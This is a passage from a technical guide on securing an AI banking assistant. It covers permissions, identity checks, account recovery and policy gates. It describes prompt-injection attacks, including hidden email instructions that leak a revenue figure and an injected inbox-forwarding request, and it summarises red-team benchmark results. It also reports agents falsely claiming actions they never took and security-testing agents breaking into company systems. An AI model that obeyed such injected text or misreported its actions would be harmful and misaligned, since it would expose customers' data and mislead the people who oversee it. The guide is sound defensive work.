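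Filtering the model's answers is a weak substitute for controlling what it reads. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that stopped Qwen3-8B from copying long passages of retrieved text. Word-for-word copying fell to zero, but an attacker who adapted their questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with three queries, because a model can state a fact in other words.

In their survey, adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the papers that measured whether protected wording reached the user, compared with 4% of those that measured whether the system blocked access. Few of the papers tested adaptive attacks, so the 4% may partly reflect weak testing.

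### When several people are involved

Checking one user's permissions is not enough when someone else will read the result. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an attack on an email assistant. Bob sends Alice an email suggesting a meeting, with hidden instructions for the model to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

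Every check on Alice's permissions succeeds, because she may read the revenue figure. Having her approve the draft does not help, and neither does a filter that looks for financial data in outgoing mail. Bhatt and colleagues argue that defences such as detecting injections or filtering output only ever work some of the time, whereas a permission check can give the same correct result every time. Their remedy is to check the permissions of everyone involved before any document enters the context. If D(u) is the set of documents that person u may read, and U is the set of people involved, the software may retrieve only

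Retrievable(U) = the documents that are in D(u) for every u in U

Bob is not allowed to read the revenue figure, so the system leaves it out. If Alice is reviewing the draft, the system can instead prompt her for explicit consent to include it.

This resembles the privilege-drop rule, but it also covers people who only receive the result. It protects them all the same way, but the set of usable documents shrinks quickly as more people are involved. If three colleagues may each read half of a company's documents, and their permissions are unrelated, they have only an eighth in common. People may also be entitled to know a fact without having permission to read the document that contains it. For example, Alice may be entitled to tell Bob a delivery date from an internal file that he cannot open, but the rule would make her consent each time.

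The bank's website assistant serves one customer at a time, so the rule changes little there. It matters more for a tool that helps staff write letters. A reply to a customer's complaint could draw on that customer's own records and the bank's published policies, but not on internal notes about the customer. A letter to two holders of a joint account could not mention one holder's private savings.

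### Training on confidential records

An organisation can also fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the organisation's own documents. This can teach the model the organisation's vocabulary and style, but it removes the point at which software could check permissions. Retrieved documents arrive with labels, but training spreads a document's influence across the model's internal numbers, and no label shows which documents shaped a particular sentence. Bhatt and colleagues add that a model can paraphrase what it learned, so searching its answers for copied text would miss some leaks.

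One proposal is that a person should be able to use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. An organisation therefore needs a group of people who may all read every document in a given set. Finding the largest such combination of people and documents is computationally hard. The proposal's practical method takes each existing access list, collects all the documents that everyone on it may read, and adds anyone else who may read them all. It then keeps the largest combination. Microsoft uses an early version of this approach in its Copilot Tuning product.

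Under this rule, a model that all employees use can learn only from documents that all of them may read. At the bank, no customer may read another customer's records, so a model that serves all customers could learn from none of those records. Permissions also change after training. If an employee loses access to a document, the organisation has to stop them from using the model or retrain it without that document. Bhatt and colleagues leave the handling of changed or incorrect permissions to future work.

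Segal, Shabtai and Elovici tried to avoid this restriction in *DOMBA* (2025), a method they first released in 2024. They divide an organisation's access levels into two groups and train one model on each group's documents. To choose the next token, the software compares how strongly each model favours each candidate relative to a typical token, and keeps the lower score:

score(t) = min(r₁(t), r₂(t))

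Suppose a confidential document names a company that the bank plans to buy. A model trained on that document might give the name a score of 100, while a second model that wasn't trained on it gives 1. Averaging the scores would give 50.5, which makes the name likely to appear. Using the lower score keeps it unlikely. To let authorised users benefit from documents they are allowed to read, the researchers also train a copy of the second model on documents at that access level, so that both models have learned from them.

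They tested the method on a small model from 2018, with recipes for ten kinds of dish and reviews of 50 films standing in for access levels. The table gives the results for recipes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. In the attack, the attacker tries to tell a secret ingredient from a decoy, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Training method | Perplexity | Success of the attack |
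|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 81% |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 54% |
| A separate model for each access level | 27.9 | Not applicable |

DOMBA kept most of the benefit of training on all the data and leaked much less. Its protection was weaker on film reviews, where the attack still succeeded 62% of the time, down from 83%. It also has to run two models for every answer, and it works only if no secret appears in both groups. That condition would be hard to meet at a bank, where one customer's details may appear in complaints, mortgage applications and fraud reports. The bank has little reason to take this risk, because retrieval can supply the same records while keeping their permissions.

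### Passwords and keys

Tools need passwords or access keys to connect to other systems. A credential broker keeps these out of the context. It is a piece of software that holds the keys and uses them on the model's behalf:

1. The model requests a tool, such as `get_balance`, without supplying a key.
2. The broker checks that the current session may use that tool.
3. It attaches a key to the request, preferably one that expires within minutes and works only for this customer and this operation.
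4. It removes any trace of the key from the reply, including error messages, and passes the result to the model.

An attacker who gets the model to print its entire context will find no key in it, but the broker cannot distinguish a permitted request that serves the customer from one that serves an attacker. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran each user's code in an isolated environment, but all of these environments fetched software packages from one internal service, where any of them could attach notes to a package and read notes left by others. An attacker could leave a task there that a victim's session then carried out with the victim's permissions. In one test, ChatGPT retrieved messages from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed them to the attacker, who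 did not need the Gmail password. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service.

A broker also keeps many keys in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Keys that expire quickly and allow only one kind of operation limit what a thief could do with them.

### How safe the conventional systems are

These controls are only as good as the permissions and software behind them, and both are often faulty.

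Employees often keep permissions they no longer need. An employee who moves from fraud investigation to marketing, for example, may keep her access to fraud files. Before the bank had an assistant, she would probably never have come across most of them. A search by meaning can bring them up whenever she asks a related question, even though the permission check works as configured. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft's Copilot could let employees read HR documents and chief executives' emails. The bank should therefore review its permissions before it connects a search tool, and remove access promptly when people change jobs.

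Caches can bypass a permission check. Software often caches the answers to common questions so that it can return them faster. If it saves Priya's answer under the text "What's my balance?", the next customer to ask could receive her balance, because the question never reaches the database. The bank should file saved answers under the customer as well as the question, or not save personal answers. Saved permissions carry a similar risk, because a former employee could keep access until the saved copy expires.

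Ordinary web flaws can also expose one user's data to another. In October, Goyal (2026) described in *Do the Math* how an attacker could put malicious code in a ChatGPT conversation and share it through a public link. When a signed-in user opened the link, the code ran with that user's access to ChatGPT. It could list their private conversations, read one and send its contents to an outside server. The attacker did not have to persuade the model of anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October.

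News of an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems came out the same week. Cathedral, a security start-up, had run AI agents under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test its systems. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and administration. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

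Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reports that these held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

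The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and did not disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic also says Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's software before turning to other companies' products, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

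The intrusion shows that confidential records are not safe just because they sit in conventional software. It also gives some support for keeping systems separate, since Anthropic says the intruders got into its sales systems but did not reach customers' conversations. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called the risk from connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). An assistant bought from a supplier is one of these outside applications, which is another reason to give it narrow access.

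Leaving records in the database is safer than copying them elsewhere, even if the database is not perfectly secure. The bank keeps its records there whether or not it has an assistant, so it already faces the risk of a flaw in that system. Copying them into a search index or a model's training data creates more places from which they can leak. Conventional software flaws are also easier to repair than a model's weakness to prompt injection. OpenAI closed both ChatGPT flaws by changing its software. The bank still has to repair such flaws quickly, because AI agents can now find them in hours.

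### What these controls cost

Permission checks take time, and a model limited to narrow queries may need several of them to answer one customer. The delay depends heavily on the design. In Budigi and Sirigiri's tests, searches limited to one client were 74% faster in a combined database than in the usual separate systems, and searches limited by date were 92% faster. The combined design also needed 93% less code to keep data consistent. However, the tests used 50,000 documents, while a bank may have millions and would first have to move them into the combined database.

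The larger drawback of narrow tools is usually the engineering work. A model that can write free-form SQL can try to answer any question about the data, whereas narrow tools require somebody to write, test and maintain each query. `get_balance` is simple, but if a customer asks whether she spent more on petrol this year than last, the assistant cannot answer until the bank builds a tool that totals spending by category.

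Some questions cannot be answered from one customer's records. If Priya asks whether other customers have complained about Hollis Garage, the row-level rules hide those complaints. The bank could publish a total for each merchant, but a total of one might reveal who complained, so the bank would need to withhold any total below a set minimum.

Limiting the tool to one customer at a time may hinder staff more than customers, because a fraud analyst's job is to compare customers. The bank could give analysts a separate assistant that writes free-form SQL against a copy of the data with names removed, under each analyst's own permissions. A mistake could still expose many people's transactions to the analyst, but customers and strangers would have no way to reach the assistant.

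## Verifying identity outside the conversation

The `get_balance` tool returns the balance of whoever has logged in, so it protects Priya Nair's balance only if nobody else can log in as her. The row-level rules behind it depend on the login too. The bank therefore needs a reliable way to identify customers when they log in, when they ask for a risky change, and when they say they can't log in.

### Why a claim in the conversation proves nothing

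If someone types "This is Priya Nair, account 40718822", a model cannot tell from the words alone whether that person is Priya or a thief. Asking for more details, such as her date of birth, helps only a little, since a thief may already have them from an old data breach.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) distinguishes authentication, verification and authorisation, which are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, verification establishes whether evidence supports what they say, and authorisation establishes whether they may have what they ask for. Suppose Priya asks her bank for a refund, saying a branch manager promised her one. Her login establishes who she is, but the bank still has to find a record of the promise and check that its policy allows the refund.

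A model that judges identity for itself can trust an impostor or reject a genuine person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that spotted someone posing as its owner in one chat channel, then accepted the same display name in a new channel. In another test, two agents dismissed an email as social engineering (manipulating someone into granting access or giving up information). They refused every other proof of identity the tester offered and never seriously considered that the claim might be true. The agents could check identities only through the same platforms an attacker might have taken over.

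Alternatively, separate software can check identity and give the model only the result. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents on a simulated utility company's billing line, uses this design. The caller gives an account number, a full name and one further detail, which can be the last four digits of a payment card, a postcode or the amount of the last bill. The agent passes these to a verification tool. If they don't match, the tool reports how many attempts remain but not which detail was wrong, and it locks after three failures.

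The account tools refuse every request until verification succeeds. They then use the account that the software verified and ignore any account number from the model. A caller who persuades the model with a story therefore cannot access an account. The model might invent an answer, such as which detail was wrong, but it cannot look up the real one.

The identity evidence in this example is weaker than the design. A single stolen bill could show the account number, name, postcode and amount, which is everything a thief needs to pass the identity check.

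### An address change, step by step

A bank has better evidence available, because most of its customers have registered a phone. The change of address, which the bank moved from the assistant to a form, could work like this:

1. Priya tells the assistant that she has moved house, and opens the form with the button that appears.
2. She enters her new address. The server takes her customer number from her existing session, so the form has no field for it.
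3. The server sends a request to her registered phone. The bank's app shows the new address and asks her to approve it with her fingerprint or PIN.
4. When she approves, the bank's identity service issues a token that permits one action. It names the customer, the action and the new address, and expires after five minutes.
5. The address system checks the token, makes the change and marks the token as used, so nobody can use it again.
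6. The bank writes to her old address, and to the email address it already had, to say that her address has changed and how to object. It waits a week before posting any new card.
7. The server tells the assistant that the change is complete.

The identity service signs the token by adding a value computed from the token's contents and a secret key. If anyone alters the address in the token, the signature no longer matches and the address system rejects the token. The model never receives the token or the key. An injection could make the model write "identity verified", but this would have no effect because the address system does not read the conversation.

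A thief who has stolen Priya's session gets as far as the third step and then needs her phone. A fraudster might instead ring her and talk her into approving the request, even though the app shows an address she doesn't recognise. If she approves it, the letter to her old address gives her a chance to object before a card goes out. That letter should not include the new address, because she may have moved to get away from someone who still lives at the old one.

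Contacting the customer through details already on file is an old precaution. In *Domijn* (2026), researchers phoned companies that sell domain names and tried to get into an account by impersonating its owner. None of their attempts worked. The researchers recommend calling the number on file or writing to the registered address, because the real owner would then notice the attempt.

For customers without the app, the bank can text a six-digit code and allow five tries. If the code is random and has a million possible values, the chance of guessing it is

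P = 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005%

or 1 in 200,000. Nothing an attacker says to the model changes this figure, because the software that compares the codes does not read what they say.

The bank has to limit how many codes it sends as well as how many guesses it allows. An attacker who could request a new code after every five guesses would have an even chance of success after about 139,000 codes. If the bank sends each customer at most three codes a day, reaching that number would take about 127 years. But in account recovery, where no login comes first, an attacker could make five guesses at each of a million customers' codes and expect to get into five accounts. The bank also has to watch for failed guesses spread across many accounts.

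Priya should type the code into the form and never into the chat. A code in the chat would enter the model's context and the bank's logs. Customers who are used to giving codes to an assistant may also be more willing to give one to a fraudster who imitates it.

### Whether models follow identity rules under pressure

Instead of using the token, a team could instruct the model to change account details only for verified customers. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule like this on simulated retail assistants. The attacker was a group of models that studied the company's policy and planned what to say and what to leave out. It got GPT-4o to act without authenticating the user in 6.7% of attempts, and Qwen2.5-70B in 46.7%.

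Newer models do better in a simpler test. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as support agents for simulated customers who wanted to change the email address on an account. A system message reported whether the customer had passed verification, and the policy allowed the change only if they had. The customers then claimed authority, said that others agreed with them, cited a source or repeated the demand.

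Five of the seven models, including two versions of GPT-6, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. The other two were small models. Ministral 3B made the change for unverified customers in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B did so in only 12 of 960, but it refused half of the verified customers and falsely told another 20% that it had made the change.

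The five good results suggest that a capable model usually follows a clear verification result from trusted software. They do not show that it would withstand a determined attacker, because the customers in this test followed a script and never tried to forge the system message. In the same study, Llama 3.3 gave up correct answers to exam questions in at least 96% of conversations when a user pushed back, yet it never broke the verification rule. A bank therefore can't judge how a model will handle account changes from how often it gives up correct answers.

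Bank agents did much worse when the caller could change tactics. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave four agents 17 banking tools and 698 internal policy documents, then had a simulated caller attempt 107 frauds. The agents handled between 49% and 65% of them safely. Each agent tried each task only once, and the grading was strict, since an agent could fail by giving the wrong reason for passing a case to staff. Both researchers work for LeanMCP, a software company.

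Some of the tasks depend on what happened earlier in the call. For example, a correct recovery code looks valid by itself, but it is suspicious if the caller has just given one that was almost right. A model may lose track of the failed attempt in a long conversation, whereas software can count failures and lock the account. Identity checks do not help with two of the agents' most common weaknesses, handling customers who make false claims about their own accounts and customers who move money for criminals, because in both cases the caller really is the customer.

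*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) also found that conversation makes agents easier to attack. Across 14 models and eight kinds of attack, including identity spoofing, the attack success rate was 26.9% when the agent worked alone and 41.1% when a simulated user took part. Several conditions changed at once, so the conversation may not explain all of the difference. The benchmark's refund test checks the refund log for payments to unverified customers, whatever the agent said to them, and that check is worth copying.

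That matters because models often claim to have done things they haven't. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents, which act for one user across apps for payments, shopping and messages. GPT-5.4 played an attacker who posed as someone the user trusted and tried to obtain money or passwords. Across 160 tasks in Chinese, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have taken an action when it had called no tool. In one example, an agent said it had already called the police.

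Without extra safety instructions, every model checked fewer than 32% of the claims it could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, but attackers still succeeded against it in 75% of tasks. In a quarter of the tasks, the attacker's accomplices controlled the channels an agent would use to check claims, and they confirmed the attacker's story.

Safety instructions in the prompt cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the rate rose to 45.0% when the attacker added injected commands to the same conversations. An instruction can work very well against one kind of pressure and badly against another, while the six-digit code works equally well against both.

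### The Instagram account-recovery case

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, describes an identity check that failed in a real deployment. Instagram users locked out of their accounts could ask an AI-assisted tool, High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that did not match the one on the account, but it sent links to unrelated addresses. Whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone.

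The attacks began on 17 April and Meta discovered them on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. SecurityWeek reports that up to 20,225 people were affected, 37 of them in Nebraska according to the letter. The total covers accounts that had no two-factor authentication, had their passwords reset through the tool, and were probably entered by an intruder. It is an upper limit because the real owners may have made some of the resets. The hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

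Meta said it did not know what information the hackers had seen. They could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details. They also took short account names, which they said could sell for more than half a million dollars in total, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

The hackers could still reset passwords on accounts with two-factor authentication, but they could not log in, because the second check did not depend on the first. They said their method failed on every such account. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have been enough.

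On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the links it had sent. It also required affected users to authenticate again before using their accounts. Meta said it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that Meta is examining its other chatbots.

### Too much power or a missing check

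Observers disagree with Meta about the cause. Willison (2026) blames the decision to connect a support bot to the whole recovery process. He thinks the attack barely counts as prompt injection, because the attackers just asked for what they wanted. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high profile Instagram accounts* argues that an irreversible step such as a password reset needed a fixed check, like a confirmation sent to the original email address or a notification to an already verified device.

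Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path skipped the email address comparison. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

This explanation fits the known facts, though it also suits Meta, since a bug sounds easier to fix than an unreliable model. If an ordinary web form had used the same faulty code, an attacker could have typed the same address into it and received the same link. A more cautious model might have refused some of the requests, but it could only have guessed which ones to refuse unless software gave it the address on file.

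Willison's criticism is also right, because the tool let the model do more than the task required. Meta intended the system to reject unfamiliar addresses, so the model never needed to supply an address. A tool that had no email address field and always sent the link to the address on file would have served the same users. The bank's `get_balance` tool leaves out the customer number for the same reason.

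The case shows the limits of external controls. Anderson required a reference monitor to be invoked every time and to be small enough to test completely, but Meta's check was not invoked on at least one route. Such a check is safest inside the service that sends the links, because the website, the phone line and the assistant then all have to pass through it. The bank should test each route by asking for a link to be sent to the wrong address and confirming that the service refuses.

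Monitoring might also have shortened the attack, which lasted about six weeks. No reset links should have been sent to unfamiliar addresses, so an alert on the first one would have revealed the bug.

Meta's decision to automate recovery is understandable, because getting back into a locked Instagram account could take weeks, according to the security blog Cybersecguru (quoted by Krebs on Security). In the same Krebs article, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, points out that human support staff can be deceived too. Resets would therefore still need a fixed check if people handled them.

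### What Intigriti found in support chatbots

Other companies' support systems have similar gaps. Intigriti runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes flaws that De Ceukelaire found in AI support agents. Reporting them earned De Ceukelaire more than $50,000 in a few weekends.

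Several of the agents accepted requests by email but did not properly check that the sender owned the account. In some cases, De Ceukelaire could make an agent act for another customer and read its reply. One agent required an emailed code before changing a phone number, but its limit on guesses could be reset. The bank should count failures against the customer's account, whatever address or channel the guesser uses.

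Automated phone lines often had weaker checks than chat. Some accepted the caller's number as proof of identity, which a criminal can fake. Others required details that were easy to guess, and an attacker got into one account by repeatedly guessing the last four digits of a social security number. Those digits have only 10,000 possible values, so five guesses have a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, 100 times the chance for a six-digit code.

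In another case, the attacker verified their own identity but received someone else's profile. Two parts of the system had interpreted the same email address differently, so one approved the attacker and the other fetched the victim's record. The bank can prevent this by looking up the customer number once, during authentication, and using it in every later step.

These are a skilled researcher's successful attempts to find flaws, so they do not show how common such flaws are. But they suggest that many of the weaknesses are in the software between a login and an account, where a better model would make little difference.

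### Acting with the customer's rights

After the bank has identified Priya, the assistant still needs permission to use other systems on her behalf. It can act through a shared service account or with her own access rights.

In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede reports on a month of attacks against two assistants that a company's employees used in Slack, a workplace chat program. The assistants were confused deputies because they acted through service accounts with more access than the employees had. In conversations with several people, one assistant revealed other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. An assistant also kept its access to GitHub, where developers store code, after the user disconnected it.

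The standard way to pass on a user's rights is token exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defined it in 2020 as an extension of OAuth, a system for granting an application access without giving it a password. At the bank it would work as follows:

1. Priya logs in, and the bank's identity service issues a token for her session.
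2. When the assistant needs her payments, its software sends the identity service her token and proof of its own identity.
3. The identity service issues a new token, which states that the assistant is acting for Priya and may read her payments for the next five minutes.
4. The payments system checks this token, returns her transactions and records both names in its log.

The new token should permit only

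Allowed = customer's rights ∩ assistant's rights ∩ task's needs

where ∩ means the overlap. Priya may send money from her account, but the assistant may not, so no token it receives will allow a transfer. The assistant may read payments for any customer who is logged in, but Priya may read only her own.

Recording both names is better than letting the assistant pose as Priya. If a customer later disputes a change, the bank can check the log to see whether she made it herself. The bank can also block the assistant without locking out its customers.

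A thief can use a stolen credential only until it expires, so a five-minute token leaves far less time for misuse than a 90-day key. Short lifetimes also help when a user disconnects an assistant, provided it can't obtain new tokens. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a cancelled token may keep working until it expires. The drawback is that every tool depends on the identity service, so the assistant stops working if that service fails.

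Some tasks run without a user, such as a nightly job that sorts the bank's incoming emails. That job needs its own identity and a service account that has only the permissions required to sort those emails.

Standards for identifying agents are less settled than those for identifying people. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, bases its authorisation on OAuth and forbids tool servers from forwarding received tokens to other services. The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing ways for programs to prove their identity to each other across systems. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how existing identity standards might apply to AI agents.

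Knowing which agent is calling doesn't establish whether its claims are true or whether it has the authority to make a request. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* gives the example of an agent that asks another service to check the evidence for a report. The service calls itself the verification coordinator, says the report has been checked and asks for immediate publication. Even if the service's identity is valid, that is not evidence that the report is correct, nor does it give the service the right to order publication.

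Banks will also have to deal with their customers' agents. He et al. point to programmes from Visa and Mastercard that aim to let agents pay for things on a user's behalf. If a customer, Priya, gives her agent her password, the bank cannot tell which of them has logged in. If the agent instead logs in with a token that names both of them, the bank could let it read her balance but require her fingerprint to change her address. An ordinary "approve" button on her phone would not be enough, because an agent running on the phone might press it.

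### Recovering a lost account

All of these checks work only if Priya still has something the bank recognises. If she loses her phone and forgets her password, the bank has to let her back in without the evidence it normally relies on, and a thief can tell the bank the same story.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, completed in 2025) set out four ways to recover an account. The guidelines apply to US federal services, but a bank elsewhere can use them as a benchmark.

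| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | The customer stores a long random code in advance | She may lose it, or keep it on the lost phone |
| Issued code | The bank sends a code to an address or number it has already validated | She may have lost the phone or moved house |
| Recovery contact | Someone she chose in advance receives a code for her | A thief may deceive the contact, or she may no longer trust them |
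| Repeated identity check | She proves her identity again, for example with a passport | It is slow and collects sensitive data |

To recover an account that normally requires two factors, a customer needs two recovery codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a factor she still has, or a repeated identity check. A code expires after ten minutes if the bank sends it by text and after 24 hours if by email. The bank must notify the customer whenever someone recovers her account.

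Instagram's tool broke the most basic of these rules by sending reset links to addresses nobody had validated. Opening a link sent to an address the requester has just typed in shows only that the requester can read email at that address.

Strict recovery rules shut out real customers. NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), from the association of US state attorneys general, quotes the owner of a blocked Instagram business account whose attempts to reach Meta had ended in "complete failure". Suppose 10,000 people a month ask the bank to restore their access, and 100 of them are thieves. A check that stops 95% of thieves and wrongly rejects 5% of customers would stop 95 thieves and turn away 495 customers. The bank could turn away fewer customers by offering a second method to anyone who fails the first, though each extra method also gives thieves another chance.

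Customers without a second device are more likely to need help. They may share a phone with a relative or be unable to afford one. The bank can offer them a printed recovery code, a small hardware key or an appointment at a branch. A letter to the registered address also works, but it takes days and will not reach someone who has moved without telling the bank.

Stronger checks also mean collecting more personal data, such as phone numbers, the names of recovery contacts and copies of passports. One company in the *Domijn* study asked callers to email its general support address a copy of their identity card with everything but the name covered. Covering the other details limits what the company collects but leaves little to compare with the account. At the bank, a passport sent to the support address could end up in the context of the model that sorts emails. The bank should take documents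 through a separate upload page, record whether the check succeeded, and delete the copies as soon as the law allows.

Attackers can choose the weakest route. If the app requires a fingerprint but the phone line accepts four digits, a thief will ring the phone line. The bank should use one account recovery service for its website, app, branches and phone line, with the same rules and a shared count of failed attempts. It can also block payments to new recipients for a few days after a recovery, so that the real owner has time to see the notice and object. A customer who fails every check but insists that the account is hers should go to a member of staff, who must apply the same standard of evidence.

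## Limiting the actions the model can trigger

Once the bank has identified a customer, the assistant can act with some of her rights, but it could still cause harm using only those rights. For example, it may request refunds for her because she is allowed to request them herself. The bank has decided that fixed software will check each request against its refund policy, so staff must now turn that policy into exact rules.

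### A policy gate for fee refunds

A policy gate is software that checks every tool call the model proposes against fixed rules before carrying it out. The gate compares the tool, its arguments, the user and any running totals with the rules, then allows the call, refuses it or escalates it to a person. If no rule covers the call, the gate refuses it.

The bank's refund tool, `refund_fee`, takes a single argument, the reference number of a fee in the bank's ledger. It has no argument for the amount or the destination, because the ledger already holds both. Staff write four rules:

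| Rule | Where the gate gets the facts | If the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| The fee belongs to the customer's own account | Session and ledger | Refuse |
| The fee is no more than 60 days old | Ledger and server clock | Escalate |
| The fee is at most £50 | Ledger | Escalate |
| The customer has had no other refund this month | Refund log | Escalate |

None of these facts comes from the conversation, so nothing the customer types can change them.

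Suppose Priya Nair writes on 5 December that she paid her credit card bill late because she was in hospital. The model finds a £12 late-payment fee from 20 November and produces the call `refund_fee("F-20931")`. The gate confirms that the fee belongs to Priya's account, is 15 days old and under £50, and that she has had no refund in December. It allows the call, and £12 goes back to the account that paid the fee.

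Suppose the model swaps two digits and produces `refund_fee("F-20913")`, a call to refund another customer's fee. The gate refuses the call under the first rule, as it would if an attacker had supplied the number, and returns an error so the model can try again. The gate should return the same error message for a fee number that does not exist, because otherwise a customer could use the tool to find out which numbers are real.

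If the model sends two refund calls at the same moment, the gate may check the log for both before either refund appears there, and allow both even if together they exceed the monthly limit. The software therefore has to check the log and record the refund in one database transaction, which no other request can interrupt.

The gate does not check whether Priya was really in hospital. The bank has accepted that some customers will invent a reason, and the limits cap the cost at £50 a month for each of them. But if a faulty update made the assistant refund a £50 fee to each of 100,000 customers, the bank would lose £5 million even though every refund complied with the four rules. The bank should therefore add a daily limit on total refunds across all customers and send every refund above it to staff.

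### Rules written by a model

Staff can write the rules that limit an assistant's actions if it has only a few tasks, but a general office assistant may have dozens of tools and receive requests that nobody foresaw. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

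1. The policy model, which writes the rules, reads the request and allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes new rules that also allow the agent to read emails, look up Slack details and post messages.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.
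4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the gate blocks the call.

The injection might also persuade the policy model to propose a rule that allows forwarding. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can work out whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. A change takes effect automatically only if

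Allowed(new rules) ⊆ Allowed(old rules)

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot grow without it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the software approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Automatic approval is risky because it removes the protection against a deceived policy model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in tool results could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules.

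In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested that weakness using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy model. In their adaptive attack, they described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the policy model to allow it.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
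| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent greatly reduced attack success, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, possibly because wording that made the action look harmless to the policy model also gave the agent less reason to take it. The low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

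The test was also small. It used eight user tasks from each of three groups, and in the office group no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers tried only one adaptive design, which they wrote by hand, and they call their findings preliminary. They work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent security based on this kind of control and so benefits from a good result.

### Six design patterns

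A gate checks each call as it arrives, but the agent's design determines which calls an attacker can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
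|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Injections in tool results | A wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Tool calls outside the plan | False contents, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which the system combines with the others | One document affecting how the system reads another | A false answer about the malicious document itself |
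| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Untrusted text reaching the planning model | False values from the quarantined model |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps outside the program | False contents, as with a fixed plan |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The user's wording influencing the answer | Injections in the data that remains |

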